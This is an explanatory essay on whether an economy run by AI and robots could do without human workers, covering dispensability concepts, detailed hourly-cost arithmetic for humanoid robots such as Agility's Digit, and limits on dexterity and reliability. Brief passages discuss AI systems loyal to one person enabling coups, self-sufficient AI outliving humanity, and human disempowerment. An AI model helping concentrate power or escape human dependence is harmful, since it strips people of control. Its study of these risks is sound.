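# Could an AI-run economy do without people? Robot costs, human labour and the difference between displacement and extinction

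## What it means for an economy to need people

Every economy so far has depended on people. They grow the food, write the software and repair the machines. They also buy most of what is produced, own the land and the firms, pay taxes and serve in armies. Robots and artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to require human thought, could together take over much or perhaps all of this. Economists have mostly asked how that would affect wages and growth, while researchers who study the risks of AI ask about power and survival. Both groups discuss whether an economy would still "need" people, but they often mean different things by the word.

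### Labour, capital and one more worker

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which is the work people do, and capital, which means the machines, buildings and other lasting equipment they use. A bakery's oven and its bakers are complements, because each makes the other more useful and neither can make bread alone. A mixing machine and a worker who kneads by hand are substitutes, because the owner can get the same dough from either and will choose whichever costs less.

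The marginal product of labour is what one more worker adds to output when nothing else changes. If an eleventh baker would add twenty loaves a day, a sensible owner will pay that baker no more than those loaves bring in, and in a competitive market wages tend towards that amount. But the marginal product measures only what the last baker hired adds, not what the bakery would lose if all eleven stayed at home, which is its entire output.

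AI fits awkwardly into this scheme. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, speak of "artificial labour", which does a worker's tasks but which a firm can buy, own and multiply like any other equipment. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) expresses a similar idea in a formula:

Y = A F(K, L + M)

In the formula, Y is output, A is the state of technology, K is capital, L is human labour, M is machines that can do whatever labour does, and F is how the inputs combine. Because L and M are added together, a unit of one can replace a unit of the other. In the industrial age, there was no M. Capital grew faster than the number of workers, so labour became the bottleneck and its average returns rose to about twenty times what a person needs to subsist. Once firms can manufacture M, nothing in the formula ensures that people keep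 that premium.

How much an economy would lose without its workers depends on whether their contribution multiplies that of machines or only adds to it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models the shift from the first case to the second. It assumes that computing power keeps growing and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which Restrepo defines as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In a simplified example, an economy has 1,000 units of computing power and 10 of human skill. If output is the two multiplied together, removing the people cuts it from 10,000 to zero. If output is their sum, it falls only from 1,010 to 1,000, and the loss becomes a smaller share of output as computing power grows. Restrepo's economy becomes additive once machines can do all bottleneck work, meaning the tasks without which output cannot keep growing,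 such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes Restrepo's conclusion. It argues that the real bottleneck is the cost of having humans verify AI output, and that an economy that expands unverified AI work will fill up with output that looks valuable but is not. People "will indeed be missed" because they are needed to check the work and answer for mistakes. The two papers disagree less about economics than about what machines will be able to do. Restrepo assumes systems that need no human guidance. If those systems can also do the checking, the objection no longer applies, and if they cannot, they are not AGI in Restrepo's sense.

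### A clerk, a landlord, a citizen and a technician

Displacement means that people lose particular jobs or tasks to machines, whether or not they find other work. A data-entry clerk is displaced when her employer buys software and lets her go. The firm can evidently manage without her, but most firms could manage without most single employees, so her dismissal doesn't show that the economy could do without people in general. Economic dispensability means that output would barely fall if all people stopped working. Today, as Restrepo writes, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse".

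A landlord who does no work may live very well even though the economy does not need his labour, because his income comes from owning property. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) bases much of its optimism on this point. It argues that wages could collapse while living standards rise, because people can also receive income from investments, rent and government transfers. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have a stake in this conclusion, since their company, Mechanize, exists to bring about full automation. But *The Intelligence Curse*, a much gloomier 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, agrees that land and energy keep their value when labour does not. The landlord still depends on the state to honour his title deed. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing could be in trouble, though they think the risk is small for citizens of rich democracies.

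Barnett and colleagues use Qatar as their model of a comfortable future. According to *Qatar*, a table that the Gulf migration research programme GLMM drew from the country's 2024 labour force survey, 2,113,029 of the 2,240,506 economically active people were foreigners, about 94 percent. In the private sector, Qataris held 10,223 of nearly 1.8 million jobs. If every citizen stopped work, most building, cooking and driving would carry on. Yet citizens do well, with minimum pensions that Barnett and colleagues put at more than $5,700 a month. The comparison is limited because Qatar's economy needs people as much as any other, even though few of them have to be Qatari.

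Rulers who have oil money do not necessarily share it. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most of the population lived in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the generosity of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to rulers' fear of revolt.

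That fear concerns a separate kind of dependence. Strategic dispensability means that whoever holds power (a state, a firm or an AI system) can keep it without the cooperation of most people. No ruler has yet been able to do this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, any of whom can refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could remove that constraint, but only if they were far more capable than the systems of 2025 and if armies and governments used them. Economic and strategic dispensability need not arrive together. A government might automate its army while farms still ran on human labour, or keep human soldiers and contested elections in a country where hardly anyone had a job. Qatar's citizens again show the difference. They are marginal in the private sector but fill more than half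 the posts in government departments, though the number of posts doesn't show how much a ruler depends on the people in them.

The technician in a chip factory is the hardest of the four to replace. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He suggests that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know the quirks and settings of particular machines. Experienced workers' unwritten know-how is called tacit knowledge. Cotra answers that AI systems could learn the same things through training or trial and error.

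As long as AI depends on work that only human technicians can do, it cannot outlive humanity for long. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems, with their chips, power, factories and robots, that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Cotra (2026) proposed this milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* as a clearer target for forecasts than AGI. AI could reach it without anyone dying. Extinction is the death of every human being, whereas people could lose their jobs, and even control of their governments, with all eight billion of them still alive.

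### When price and necessity come apart

Pay reflects what one more hour of work adds, which can be far from what everyone would lose if the work stopped. Oil shows how wide this gap can be. For small disturbances in a perfectly competitive economy, Hulten's theorem gives the percentage change in total output as the percentage change in an industry's efficiency multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of total output). Oil sales were 2 percent of world GDP in 1972, so a 1 percent loss of efficiency among oil producers should have reduced world output by about 0.02 percent.

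Baqaee (2025) explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* that the rule can fail badly when the shock is large. By 1980, after the Arab embargo and the Iranian Revolution, oil's share had climbed to almost 8 percent, and a disruption of the same size would have done four times as much damage as in 1972. Buyers could not easily replace oil, so they spent more on it and got less. Oil's modest share in 1972 had understated how much they depended on it.

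As with oil, the wages of chip technicians could be a misleading guide to how much the economy depends on them. Those wages are a tiny part of world income, and would remain so even if machines had taken nearly every other job. Most people might then be unemployed while a few thousand specialists remained indispensable. Cotra thinks it plausible that an AI civilisation with millions of robots could get by with only thousands of humans. Lee's first guess is tens of millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered across the world. Someone has to be at the mine in Chile, and someone has to crawl under the floor to connect the fibre. Even tens of millions would be about 1 percent of humanity at most. Cotra also expects a period in which nobody can be sure how irreplaceable the last few workers are.

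Price can also mislead in the opposite direction, because people may have jobs even when the economy could do without them. Restrepo distinguishes the work machines could do from the work worth giving them while computing power is scarce. Suppose a robot barber costs $40 an hour to run and a human barber will work for $25. The human keeps the job, although the machine could do it just as well. If every barber retired, an hour of haircutting would cost $15 more, and customers would notice little other difference. An economy with full employment might therefore still be able to do without human workers.

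### What people supply

Labour is the most familiar thing an economy gets from people. It includes maintenance, which matters in its own right because an automated factory stops if a worn-out bearing isn't replaced. People also provide demand. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts consumer spending at around 70 percent of American GDP and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital or land, at around 60 percent. These figures are connected because most households can spend only what they earn. If wages disappeared and no other income replaced them, firms that sell to households would lose their customers.

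An economy can also depend on people as owners. A machine runs the same whoever owns it, so owners matter because other people enforce their claims and because somebody has to pay for the next machine. Part of that money comes from workers' savings. Edhan and Hellman model how automation can shrink the pool of savings that finances it if it cuts wages too quickly. They use "automation breakaway" for the point at which saving out of the income from physical capital and artificial labour covers all the investment that further automation requires. A step in automation can strengthen breakaway even when it lowers total output, provided it shifts enough income from workers to the owners of machines. The model gives the conditions for breakaway but doesn't predict when they will be met. It also identifies a way automation could still depend on people after it no longer needed their labour.

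States need taxes and armed force, and have historically got both from their populations. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in arguing that this reliance pushed governments to become more inclusive, because a state that wanted skilled taxpayers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that powerful organisations have two motives for looking after people: people bring in revenue, and they can affect whether those organisations stay in power. If both motives disappeared, people might still be comfortable for a time. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for the case where humans stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, and "absolute disempowerment" for the case where they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich by every usual measure.

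### Desk work first

As of late 2026, machines are taking over cognitive work faster than physical work, so these dependencies may weaken at very different times. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, published a measure of how far each occupation's tasks appear in actual use of Claude, giving more weight to uses in which the AI does the task itself. The Decoder reports coverage of 74.5 percent for computer programmers, 70.1 percent for customer service representatives and 67.1 percent for data-entry workers. Coverage was zero for 30 percent of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders. Some of that contrast comes from the measure itself, since data on the use of a language model would hardly capture work done by kitchen robots. But Cotra and Lee, who disagree about almost everything else, both accept that the humanoid robots now in production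 are not yet very useful.

Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI, and only suggestive evidence that employers in those fields had slowed their hiring of young people. If the pattern holds, clerks will lose their jobs well before mechanics do, and AI systems may make most of the decisions in an economy that still needs people to work on its pipes and cables. Lee can imagine a society in which people wearing cameras and earpieces carry out an AI's orders, a decade or more before robots could do the same work at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

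## What an hour of robot work costs

Whether a robot can do a job at a reasonable cost depends on the fully loaded cost of the labour it would replace, meaning the wages, benefits and taxes an employer pays for an hour of human work. Agility Robotics, an American company whose two-legged robot Digit carries plastic bins around warehouses, puts this cost at $30.50 an hour for the workers Digit might replace. Published estimates for an hour of work by a humanoid, a robot built roughly in human shape, run from $2 to more than $35. At $2, hardly any manual worker in a rich country could compete on price, while at more than $35 most warehouses would keep their staff. The estimates vary so widely mainly because people count different costs and divide them by different numbers of hours.

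### What goes into the price

To price an hour of robot work, a buyer adds up what the machine will cost over its life and divides by the hours of human work it will replace:

Cost per human-equivalent hour = (purchase + deployment + years × yearly upkeep) ÷ (years × hours worked per year × output relative to a person)

Deployment is the one-off cost of fitting the robot into a site, for example by connecting it to the warehouse's software. Upkeep covers maintenance, software, electricity and any rented computing power. The hours worked depend on utilisation, the share of available hours in which a machine does useful work. A year has 8,760 hours, and a person on one full-time shift works about 2,000 of them. Most of the costs are the same whether the robot is busy or idle, so doubling its hours roughly halves the cost per hour. Output relative to a person is 1 if the robot does as much in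 an hour as a worker would, and 0.5 if it does half as much.

Published figures often leave out supervision. If one worker at $30.50 an hour watches ten robots, supervision adds $3.05 to each robot's hourly cost. If the robots get stuck so often that one worker can watch only three, it adds about $10. Integration is easy to undercount too, because a buyer may have to pay for it more than once. In the Fortune commentary *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich and the investor Navin Chaddha (2026) point out that a robot that needs an engineer every time its surroundings change is a continuing integration project.

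Downtime raises the hourly cost of a robot because the buyer must spread the total cost over fewer working hours. A robot that is at its post for ten hours but stopped for two does eight hours of work. Even a robot that never broke down would have to recharge. According to *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (Black, 2026), the newest Digit needs nine minutes of charging for every 90 minutes of work, which limits it to about 153 working hours out of the 168 in a week.

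Part of what the buyer spends on deploying, maintaining and supervising a robot pays people. A robot can therefore be cheaper than the worker it replaces and still depend on technicians. This makes a low hourly cost evidence that robots will displace workers, but much weaker evidence about whether the economy could manage without people.

### One Digit, two schedules

Agility set out its prices in a filing to American securities regulators in September 2026, before its shares began trading that November. A customer who buys the next model pays about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 to deploy it and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, as Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports. Agility assumes that a robot lasts five years. If it works one shift of 2,000 hours a year and matches a person's output, the formula gives:

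($200,000 + $20,000 + 5 × $36,000) ÷ (5 × 2,000 × 1) = $400,000 ÷ 10,000 = $40 an hour

At that price, the worker is almost $10 an hour cheaper than the robot. But Agility plans to run the robot far more, for about 120 hours a week, or 31,000 hours over the five years, according to Huxiu's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the filing. Dividing the same $400,000 by 31,000 hours gives about $13 an hour, less than half the cost of the worker.

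The robot and the worker cost the same at a point between those two schedules. That point is the robot's break-even hours, the number of hours it must work each year before its work costs less than a person's. For a bought Digit, this is $400,000 ÷ (5 × $30.50), or about 2,620 hours a year, which is 50 hours a week. BMW ran a trial of another humanoid, Figure 02, at its South Carolina plant for ten hours a day, Monday to Friday. That schedule adds up to 2,600 hours over a full year, so a Digit that kept to it without stoppages would just about break even.

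Customers can also lease the robot from Agility for about $8,500 a month, or $102,000 a year, including software and maintenance, plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Over a five-year lease, the fee adds $5,000 a year, which brings the annual total to $107,000. In *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, Rojas (2026) calculates that this is about $51 an hour for a 40-hour week and $17 for two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week. The leased robot becomes cheaper than the worker at around 68 hours a week. Dynamo's investor analysis, *Agility Robotics humanoid*, puts the threshold higher, at about 330 hours a month, or 76 a week, which corresponds to a worker who costs around $27 an hour.

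To pay for itself, Digit has to work more hours than one full-time worker. A bought robot has to cover the hours of at least one and a quarter workers, and a leased one about one and two-thirds. Agility plans for the robot to cover the hours of three, which is possible only in a workplace with enough work for three shifts.

Agility also advertises a payback period of 1.1 years. According to Huxiu, the company assumes that the robot works 120 hours a week and replaces labour costing $30.50 an hour. That saves about $190,000 in the first year, which nearly covers the $200,000 purchase price. But the calculation leaves out deployment and upkeep. With both included, the customer has to recover $220,000 from a net gain of about $154,000 a year, which takes 1.4 years. On one shift, the robot replaces $61,000 of labour a year but needs $36,000 of upkeep, so the customer would need almost nine years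 to recover the $220,000 spent on a machine expected to last five.

The filing's estimate of about $670,000 in net savings over five years also depends on the worker's cost rising by 5 percent a year. If that cost stayed at $30.50 an hour, the saving would be about $545,000. The formula also leaves out interest. A buyer who borrowed the initial $220,000 at 8 percent would pay about $45.50 an hour to run the robot for one shift a day, compared with $40 without interest.

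A harder problem with the $13 figure is that machines wear out with use. Agility assumes that a Digit lasts five years even if it works three times as much as a person. If it instead wore out after 10,000 hours, it would last about nineteen months on the 120-hour schedule, and running it for more hours each week would no longer spread the purchase price over more work. Each hour would then cost about $28, still slightly less than an hour of the worker's time.

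So far Agility has little experience of such long working lives. Its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total across nine customer sites, roughly what two robots would work over their planned lives. Huxiu adds that Agility hasn't said how many of those hours produced work that met the customer's standards, or how often people had to step in. No humanoid maker has yet published the price, useful hours, human interventions and savings for any single real project. The filing is still the best public evidence on cost. The one-shift result is especially informative because a company about to sell shares had an incentive to present its robot favourably.

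Agility's prices could also be too low to sustain. In 2025 the company had $1.8 million in sales and an operating loss of $140 million. Black reports that early customers have contracts worth $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. The materials alone for the previous model cost $125,000 per robot. Three years of payments would more than cover the materials, but they also have to cover assembly, maintenance and research. Black expects costs to fall as production grows.

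### Two robots for one worker

All these figures assume that Digit does as much in an hour as a person. Agility hasn't published how many bins Digit moves in an hour, and Rojas notes that the company agrees targets with each customer separately. According to Minevich, JPMorgan estimates that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one human worker. That estimate covers humanoids in general, so Digit may do better or worse, but applying it to Agility's prices would double the cost of replacing an hour of human work.

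| | One shift | 120 hours a week | Break-even hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, same output as a person | $40 | $13 | 50 |
| Leased, same output as a person | $51 | $17 | 68 |
| Bought, half a person's output | $80 | $26 | 101 |
| Leased, half a person's output | $103 | $34 | 135 |

At half a person's output, the leased robot no longer breaks even at 120 hours a week. It would have to work 135 hours, which leaves less than five hours a day for charging, repairs and waiting for work. The bought robot still saves money on the full schedule, but it would take 3.7 of its five years to recover the upfront cost.

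A robot's output can change a great deal after it is installed. Huxiu describes six robots from the Chinese company Robotera that sort parcels at a China Post centre in Shenzhen. In tests at Robotera's premises they handled about 600 parcels an hour, but at the centre they handled only about 100. Robotera's engineers then worked on site, adjusting the machines by day and watching them by night. The rate reached about 900 by March 2026 and about 1,200 by the end of May, equal to the fastest human sorters and above the human average of just over 1,000.

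On the first nights, then, a robot did about a tenth as much work per hour as an average sorter. At that rate, even the busiest purchased Digit would cost about $129 for each hour of human work it replaced. Six months later, the robot would be cheaper by the same kind of calculation, provided the operator could spread the cost of the engineers over enough machines. By then Robotera had more than a hundred robots in over ten centres, but it has not published their price or the cost of the months of adjustment. The case is good evidence that robots' output can catch up with people's on a narrow task, but little evidence of how quickly the same robots could learn another one.

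### Why published figures run from $2 to over $35

The lowest well-known estimate is about $2 an hour, which Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) projects as the operating cost of advanced humanoids. The consultancy's press release, *Labor for 2 dollars per hour* (2026), describes the $2 as "running costs" that robots could reach in the future. Roland Berger doesn't itemise the figure. Minevich takes it to cover energy, software, a network connection and scheduled maintenance, but not the purchase or lease of the robot.

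Running costs explain more of the gap than the omission of the robot's purchase price. Roland Berger expects an advanced humanoid to sell for $20,000 to $30,000 in 2035. A $30,000 robot would add only about $1 an hour over 31,000 hours, or $3 over five years of single shifts. Digit's software and maintenance, at $36,000 a year, come to almost $6 an hour on the 120-hour schedule and $18 on one shift. Upkeep would have to become several times cheaper to reach $2 an hour, but according to Roland Berger's own study, advanced robotic hands now last less than a year in volume use.

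JPMorgan estimates that robot work costs $10 to $12 an hour. Minevich gives an example that produces a similar figure, but doesn't present it as the bank's method. A $90,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $9 an hour in hardware, and maintenance and other expenses might bring the total to $12. At 1,000 hours a year, the hardware alone would cost $18 an hour. If JPMorgan's estimate is for one robot, and it takes two robots to match one person, replacing an hour of human work would cost $20 to $24.

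That would still be below Agility's $30.50. JPMorgan's analysts reported in November 2026 that humanoids were approaching the cost of human labour, and that running them on several shifts could save a customer about $100,000 a year, according to PC Format's *Produkcja humanoidalnych robotów w USA może sięgnąć 400 tys. sztuk* (2026). At Agility's prices, buying one Digit and running it 120 hours a week at a person's pace would save a similar amount, about $109,000 a year. On one shift, the same robot would lose its owner about $19,000 a year.

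Figures above $35 an hour, including Digit's $40 on one shift, come from reports on early industrial deployments, in which robots often work few hours and need a lot of human supervision. These figures and Roland Berger's could both be right, because the high ones mostly describe what a customer would pay now for a lightly used robot, while Roland Berger describes a mature industry in the 2030s.

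Banks also disagree about how much work a robot can do in an hour. Morgan Stanley has estimated that one humanoid costing $5 an hour could match two workers who earn $25 an hour each, as summarised in OODA Loop's *1 humanoid robot at $5/hour can do the work of 2 humans*. That makes the cost of replacing an hour of human work $2.50, against $20 to $24 on JPMorgan's assumptions. If the banks swapped output ratios but kept everything else, including the price of a robot, Morgan Stanley's figure would quadruple to $10 and JPMorgan's would fall to a quarter of its level, or $5 to $6.

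Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a company was offering humanoid home cleaning for €26 an hour and had a waiting list. The waiting list shows that people will pay that price, but the company's own cost per hour could be higher.

### How much cheaper hardware would help

The price of the machine is likely to fall. The market research firm IDTechEx expects the average price of a humanoid to drop from about $114,700 in 2024 to around $37,000 by 2030. Materials for a typical humanoid cost roughly $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them, according to figures in J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Robotics*. If the price of a Digit fell by that difference of about $85,000, an hour of its work on one shift would cost $31.50 instead of $40, about a dollar more than the worker costs.

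If the robot cost $37,000, IDTechEx's figure, and Agility's other charges stayed the same, an hour of robot work would cost about $24 on one shift. The robot would break even at about 1,550 hours a year, less than a full-time job. One that worked as fast as a person could then save money by replacing a single worker on a day shift, so employers would no longer need to run two or three shifts to justify buying it. Black reports a similar threshold from the consulting firm McKinsey, which estimated in 2025 that humanoids must cost between $20,000 and $50,000 to compete with human labour.

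Hardware makes up only half of Digit's five-year cost. If Agility gave the robot away but kept charging for deployment and upkeep, each hour of single-shift use would still cost $20. If the robot worked at half a person's pace, replacing an hour of human work would cost $40, and the employer would do better to keep the worker. Cheap hardware therefore isn't enough to make a lightly used robot cheaper than a worker unless upkeep falls or output improves.

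IDTechEx's forecast for operating costs shows the same dependence. The firm expects costs to drop below $5 an hour by around 2030 where robots are in heavy use, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. For a $37,000 robot that works 31,000 hours and costs $20,000 to deploy, upkeep would have to be less than $20,000 a year to keep the total below $5 an hour. That is a little over half of what Agility plans to charge. IDTechEx warns that an hour of robot time is not directly equivalent to an hour of human labour, because current robots vary in how steadily they run and how continuously they work.

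### Six weeks to pay back

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a much more dramatic result. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot would do $720 worth of work a day and pay for itself in about six weeks.

Replacing Binder's assumptions with Agility's in steps shows how much each change affects the payback period. Cutting the working week from 168 hours to 120 and using Agility's figure of $30.50 an hour for labour lengthens the payback from six weeks to eight. Raising the robot's price to $200,000 lengthens it to 55 weeks, roughly the 1.1 years that Agility advertises. Adding deployment and upkeep, which Binder leaves out, lengthens it to 74 weeks, and then halving the robot's output lengthens it to 3.7 years. If the robot also worked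 only one shift, it would never pay for itself, because it would replace $30,500 of labour a year and need $36,000 of upkeep.

The higher price alone makes the payback almost seven times as long. Binder argues for $30,000 because a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, such as motors, batteries and sensors, and should cost tens of thousands of dollars if factories made it in similar numbers. The Chinese company Unitree already sells the G1, a humanoid the size of a child, for about $13,500, though that is weak evidence for the price of a robot that can do a warehouse job. Tesla reportedly has a target price of $20,000 for its full-size Optimus, and Roland Berger's forecast for 2035 is close to Binder's number. But Agility plans to deploy about 800 of its new robots in 2027 and no more than 25,000 by 2035, far below the scale of the car industry.

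Binder also assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do, including controlling a robot's body. This assumption justifies treating the robot as a full replacement for a worker. Such AI might also reduce costs that Binder's short calculation ignores, since a robot that could follow spoken instructions would need less integration and supervision. But the computing power to run it would add a cost, which Binder accepts nobody can price yet. The six-week figure is a reasonable estimate for a world that already has such AI and mass-produced robots, but it doesn't describe what a warehouse could buy in 2026.

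Either condition alone could make a busy robot worthwhile. At $200,000 with human-level output, Digit recovers its cost in 1.4 years on the 120-hour schedule. At $30,000 with half a person's output, it does so in about ten months, even after Agility's charges for deployment and upkeep. On one shift, the $30,000 robot still loses money every year at that output. Lower hardware prices would therefore first affect places that already run day and night, such as parcel centres and car plants, while a small workshop would have to wait for robots that work better or cost less to run.

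### Where labour costs a tenth as much

Every threshold so far uses an American labour cost. Break-even hours are inversely proportional to that cost, so if workers cost half as much, the robot must work twice as many hours to break even. The next table holds Agility's prices and a person's output fixed and changes only what the employer pays for labour.

| Labour cost per hour | Bought Digit, hours a week to break even | Leased Digit, hours a week to break even |
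|---|---|---|
| $30.50 | 50 | 68 |
| $20 | 77 | 103 |
| $15 | 103 | 137 |
| $10 | 154 | 206 |
| $3.05 | 504 | 675 |

To match a worker who costs $10 an hour, a leased Digit would have to work more than the 168 hours in a week. A bought one would have to work 154 hours a week, slightly more than its charging time allows. Where labour costs $3.05 an hour, a tenth of Agility's benchmark, an employer would lose money even on a free Digit, because over 31,000 hours it would replace about $95,000 of human work but cost $180,000 in upkeep.

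Robots would probably be cheaper to run in such a country too. Technicians would earn less, and a buyer with access to Chinese suppliers would pay less for the hardware. Even so, Roland Berger's projection for the 2030s of $2 an hour in running costs, plus about $1 for the machine on a schedule of 120 hours a week, would only match a worker at $3 an hour. Binder's robot does better because Binder counts no running costs. Against the same worker, its payback lengthens from six weeks to about fourteen months, which is still quick for an industrial machine.

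These differences mean that employers could replace warehouse workers in Ohio years before it made sense to replace people doing the same work in a much poorer country. Like the barber who undercuts the robot, workers in the poorer country would keep their jobs only because they cost less than the machine. Their cost advantage may also shrink as labour costs rise. IDTechEx notes that labour costs in China are lower than in the United States but are growing faster.

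Wages in rich countries could fall if people compete with robots for work. Once a purchased Digit can match a person for 120 hours a week, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than about $13 an hour, including taxes and benefits, for work the robot can do. That limit falls whenever the robot becomes cheaper to buy or maintain, or more productive.

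## Dexterity, breakdowns and the supply of robots

A robot that costs $13 an hour limits a warehouse worker's pay only if it can handle what the worker handles, it can keep working without someone coming to free it, and employers can buy enough robots. Of these three, handling is improving fastest as of late 2026. Companies publish little about reliability, and humanoid makers shipped only about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses in the first half of the year.

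### Hands and the sense of touch

In the late 1980s, the computer scientist Hans Moravec and others noticed that it was easier to make a computer do well on an intelligence test than to make a machine see, move and handle things as a small child does. This pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, persists in humanoids. Fortune (2025) reports that robots could do backflips, but many still had trouble climbing stairs or picking up a glass of water. A backflip depends mostly on the robot's own body, whose weight and shape engineers know exactly, whereas a glass may be wet, full or fragile.

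*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains control models for robots, attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. Language models learn from what people write, and people don't write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and few could put it into words. If a lack of data is the whole explanation, the paradox should fade as companies record more physical work.

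In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies are recording the wrong data. Machine learning succeeded with speech and images only after engineers had found good ways to capture and encode them. Speech recognition, for example, relies on techniques that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs to hear. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Tesla and the robot maker Figure use videos of people's hands for training, but these videos capture nothing the receptors sense.

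Brooks illustrates the importance of touch with an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. But she did light the match, and she had learned the task with a sense of touch. One reader objected that a machine could learn the same task from other signals. Another mentioned a woman born without touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that factory workers often have to recognise objects by feel in places they can't see. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

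In the same month, his colleague Benjie Holson published a list of 15 household tasks that he thought robots with only cameras and simple grippers couldn't do. But within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of them, including using a key and spreading peanut butter, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The robots had no force sensors. Their wrist cameras showed how the rubber fingers and the object deformed, and the control model apparently inferred the force from that. Holson had expected useful home robots to take at least 15 years, and now says at least six.

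Most of the tasks took Physical Intelligence less than nine hours of recorded demonstrations each. A standard vision-language model, given the same demonstrations but no earlier training on robot data, completed none of them, which supports the company's view that data is the main obstacle. But the average success rate was only 52 percent, and some failures had nothing to do with data, such as when the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. The results are evidence against the claim that robots cannot learn such tasks from cameras alone, but a robot that fails about half the time is still far from ready for the profitable deployment Brooks had in mind.

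In autumn 2026, general-purpose language models also began to control robots directly. Anthropic had earlier found that such models completed at most 5.5 percent of manipulation tasks when they controlled a robot's movements themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September without special training for robots, put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on the model.

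Two months later, the robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Without touch feedback, the new model tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in this test, and its success rate at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10 to 90 percent. In an index of robot-control tests in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system's relative score rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. Performance on precision tasks, which had not measurably improved in that year, also rose sharply.

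These models are still slow. GPT-6.2 Astra takes about ten seconds over each decision, and the arm cannot correct its grip in the meantime. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, found that researchers disagree about whether such models will replace specialised ones or remain too large and slow to control a robot on their own. Playground projects that, if the recent pace holds, the best system will within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, at about $12 per task. At Agility's figure of $30.50 an hour for a warehouse worker, $12 buys about 24 minutes of work, so a person would still be cheaper for any task they could finish in less time.

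Binder argues that hands themselves are not the obstacle. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. The prosthesis is an imperfect comparison because its wearer can feel the pull of the cable, but the examples still show that, with a capable controller, much skilled work doesn't require anything like a human hand.

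### Hours between failures

Once a robot can do a task, its failure rate is what matters. Suppose a parcel robot handles 1,200 parcels an hour and gets 99 percent of them right. That leaves 12 an hour for a worker to sort out. At a minute each, they take up a fifth of the worker's time and add about $6 to the cost of each robot hour. At 99.9 percent, the extra cost is about 60 cents. On the five benchmarks that Playground has tracked longest, the best systems succeed at least 80 percent of the time on only 43 percent of tasks.

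Breakdowns also take a robot out of service:

Availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to repair)

A robot that stops after every ten hours of work and waits an hour for a technician is available 91 percent of the time. If someone can restart it in five minutes, availability rises to 99 percent, but the employer then has to keep that person nearby.

Without a count of stoppages, it is hard to judge from Agility's 65,000 hours of Digit operation how often someone had to step in. The robots would have averaged 1,000 hours between stoppages if there were 65 of them, but only one hour if there were 65,000.

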